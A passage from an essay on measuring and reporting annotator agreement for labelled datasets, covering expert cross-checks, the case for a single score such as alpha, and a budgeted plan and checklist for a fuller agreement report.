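Cross-kappa can serve as a validity check if one of the pools is made up of people the team trusts, such as doctors or experienced annotators. Wong and colleagues suggest having them relabel a random sample. If the crowdworkers agree with one another much more than the experts do, they may be copying one another, or the guidelines may have oversimplified the task. If the normalised cross-kappa is high, the crowd is a reasonable substitute for the experts.

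Comparing annotators' labels with those of trusted experts is only as reliable as the experts. Unofficial Google Data Science calls this comparison a measure of validity, but acknowledges that experts also make mistakes and face ambiguous items. Doctors are a sensible standard for the medical phrases that Artstein discussed, but it's unclear who the experts would be on whether a joke is offensive.

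### The case for a single number

Fuller reporting is a lot of work for teams that mostly want to publish a dataset, and there are good arguments for keeping a single score. It lets readers compare datasets at a glance. Teams can calculate it from labels they already have, whereas repeat labels, second annotator pools and expert reviews cost money. Klie and colleagues found that many dataset papers already omit agreement scores, and a longer list of demands might lead more teams to report nothing.

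The most serious argument is that a team with ten measures can publish only the two that look best. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions, reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.25, average pairwise agreement of 89 percent and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.88 for the same set of yes-or-no judgements by three annotators. Another team could have published only the last two figures. Requiring everyone to report alpha would remove that choice.

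Comparability is the weakest of these arguments, because a rare label can lower alpha even if the annotators are just as careful. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* supports having one headline figure to convey how much better than chance the labels are. But it finds that alpha does this poorly for complex tasks such as translation, because the acceptable level of alpha varies with the task and the difference function. Its proposed replacement estimates the minimum share of disagreements that are significantly smaller than chance would produce. This is easier to interpret, but it doesn't separate slips from differences of opinion either.

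The cost argument holds only for repeat labels. Pairwise agreement, scores for each label and the Spearman-Brown figure can be calculated from existing labels if several annotators labelled the same items and the team recorded who gave which label.

A team that reports a single number can also report selectively, by choosing the coefficient, the difference function or which annotators to drop. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main score before seeing the results, and reporting the alternatives to test how much that choice matters. Publishing the individual labels is a stronger safeguard, because readers can then calculate whatever the team left out. It is probably best to keep alpha, chosen in advance, as one line of a longer report, because it measures how much single labels depend on who gave them.

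### A minimum report on a small budget

Suppose a team has 1,000 comments, six annotators and enough money for 3,000 labels. The usual plan is three labels per comment. For the same money, the team could do this:

| Labels | Who labels what | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | All six annotators label the same 100 comments, chosen at random | Which annotators, comments and labels the disagreement involves |
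| 300 | The same six relabel 50 of those comments at least two weeks later | How much of the disagreement recurs |
| 300 | Three outsiders label the 100 shared comments | Whether other people would give similar labels |
| 1,800 | Two annotators label each of the other 900 comments | The labels themselves |

The outsiders could be new recruits from the same population, to test whether the vote shares replicate, or trusted experts, to test validity, but three people can't do both jobs. Abercrombie and colleagues used a two-week gap, but Harvey and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed standard.

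One drawback of this plan is that 900 comments get two labels instead of three, so some will end in a tie. If the two annotators disagree on a fifth of them, breaking the ties would take another 180 labels. Another drawback is the small number of repeat labels. If annotators repeat 80 percent of their labels, the margin of error is about 5 points, and somewhat more because each comment and annotator appears several times. If only ten of the 50 comments are disputed, the margin for those is about 13 points. That is precise enough to distinguish random answers from settled opinions, but not to detect a moderate difference between two datasets.

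The team could then report the results on a page:

- who the annotators were, how the team recruited them, and whose judgements the labels are supposed to represent
- whether the instructions asked for the annotators' own views or told them to apply a rule
- alpha, or another score chosen in advance, with a confidence interval, the raw agreement and how common each label is
- agreement for each pair of annotators and for each label
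- repeat agreement, overall and on disputed items, with the length of the gap
- the reliability of the averaged labels, if people will use averages, and agreement with the outsiders
- what the team found when it read through some of the labels
- how many annotators or labels the team removed, and why

James recommends the confidence interval because a score without one looks more precise than it is. With 100 shared comments, the interval can easily extend 0.1 or more on either side of alpha if one label is rare.

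A team with no money for any of this can still publish every label with the annotator's code number, the date and the version of the guidelines. Other researchers can then look for camps among the annotators, compare groups and recruit a second pool years later. They probably can't collect the repeat labels, because by then the original annotators will no longer be available.
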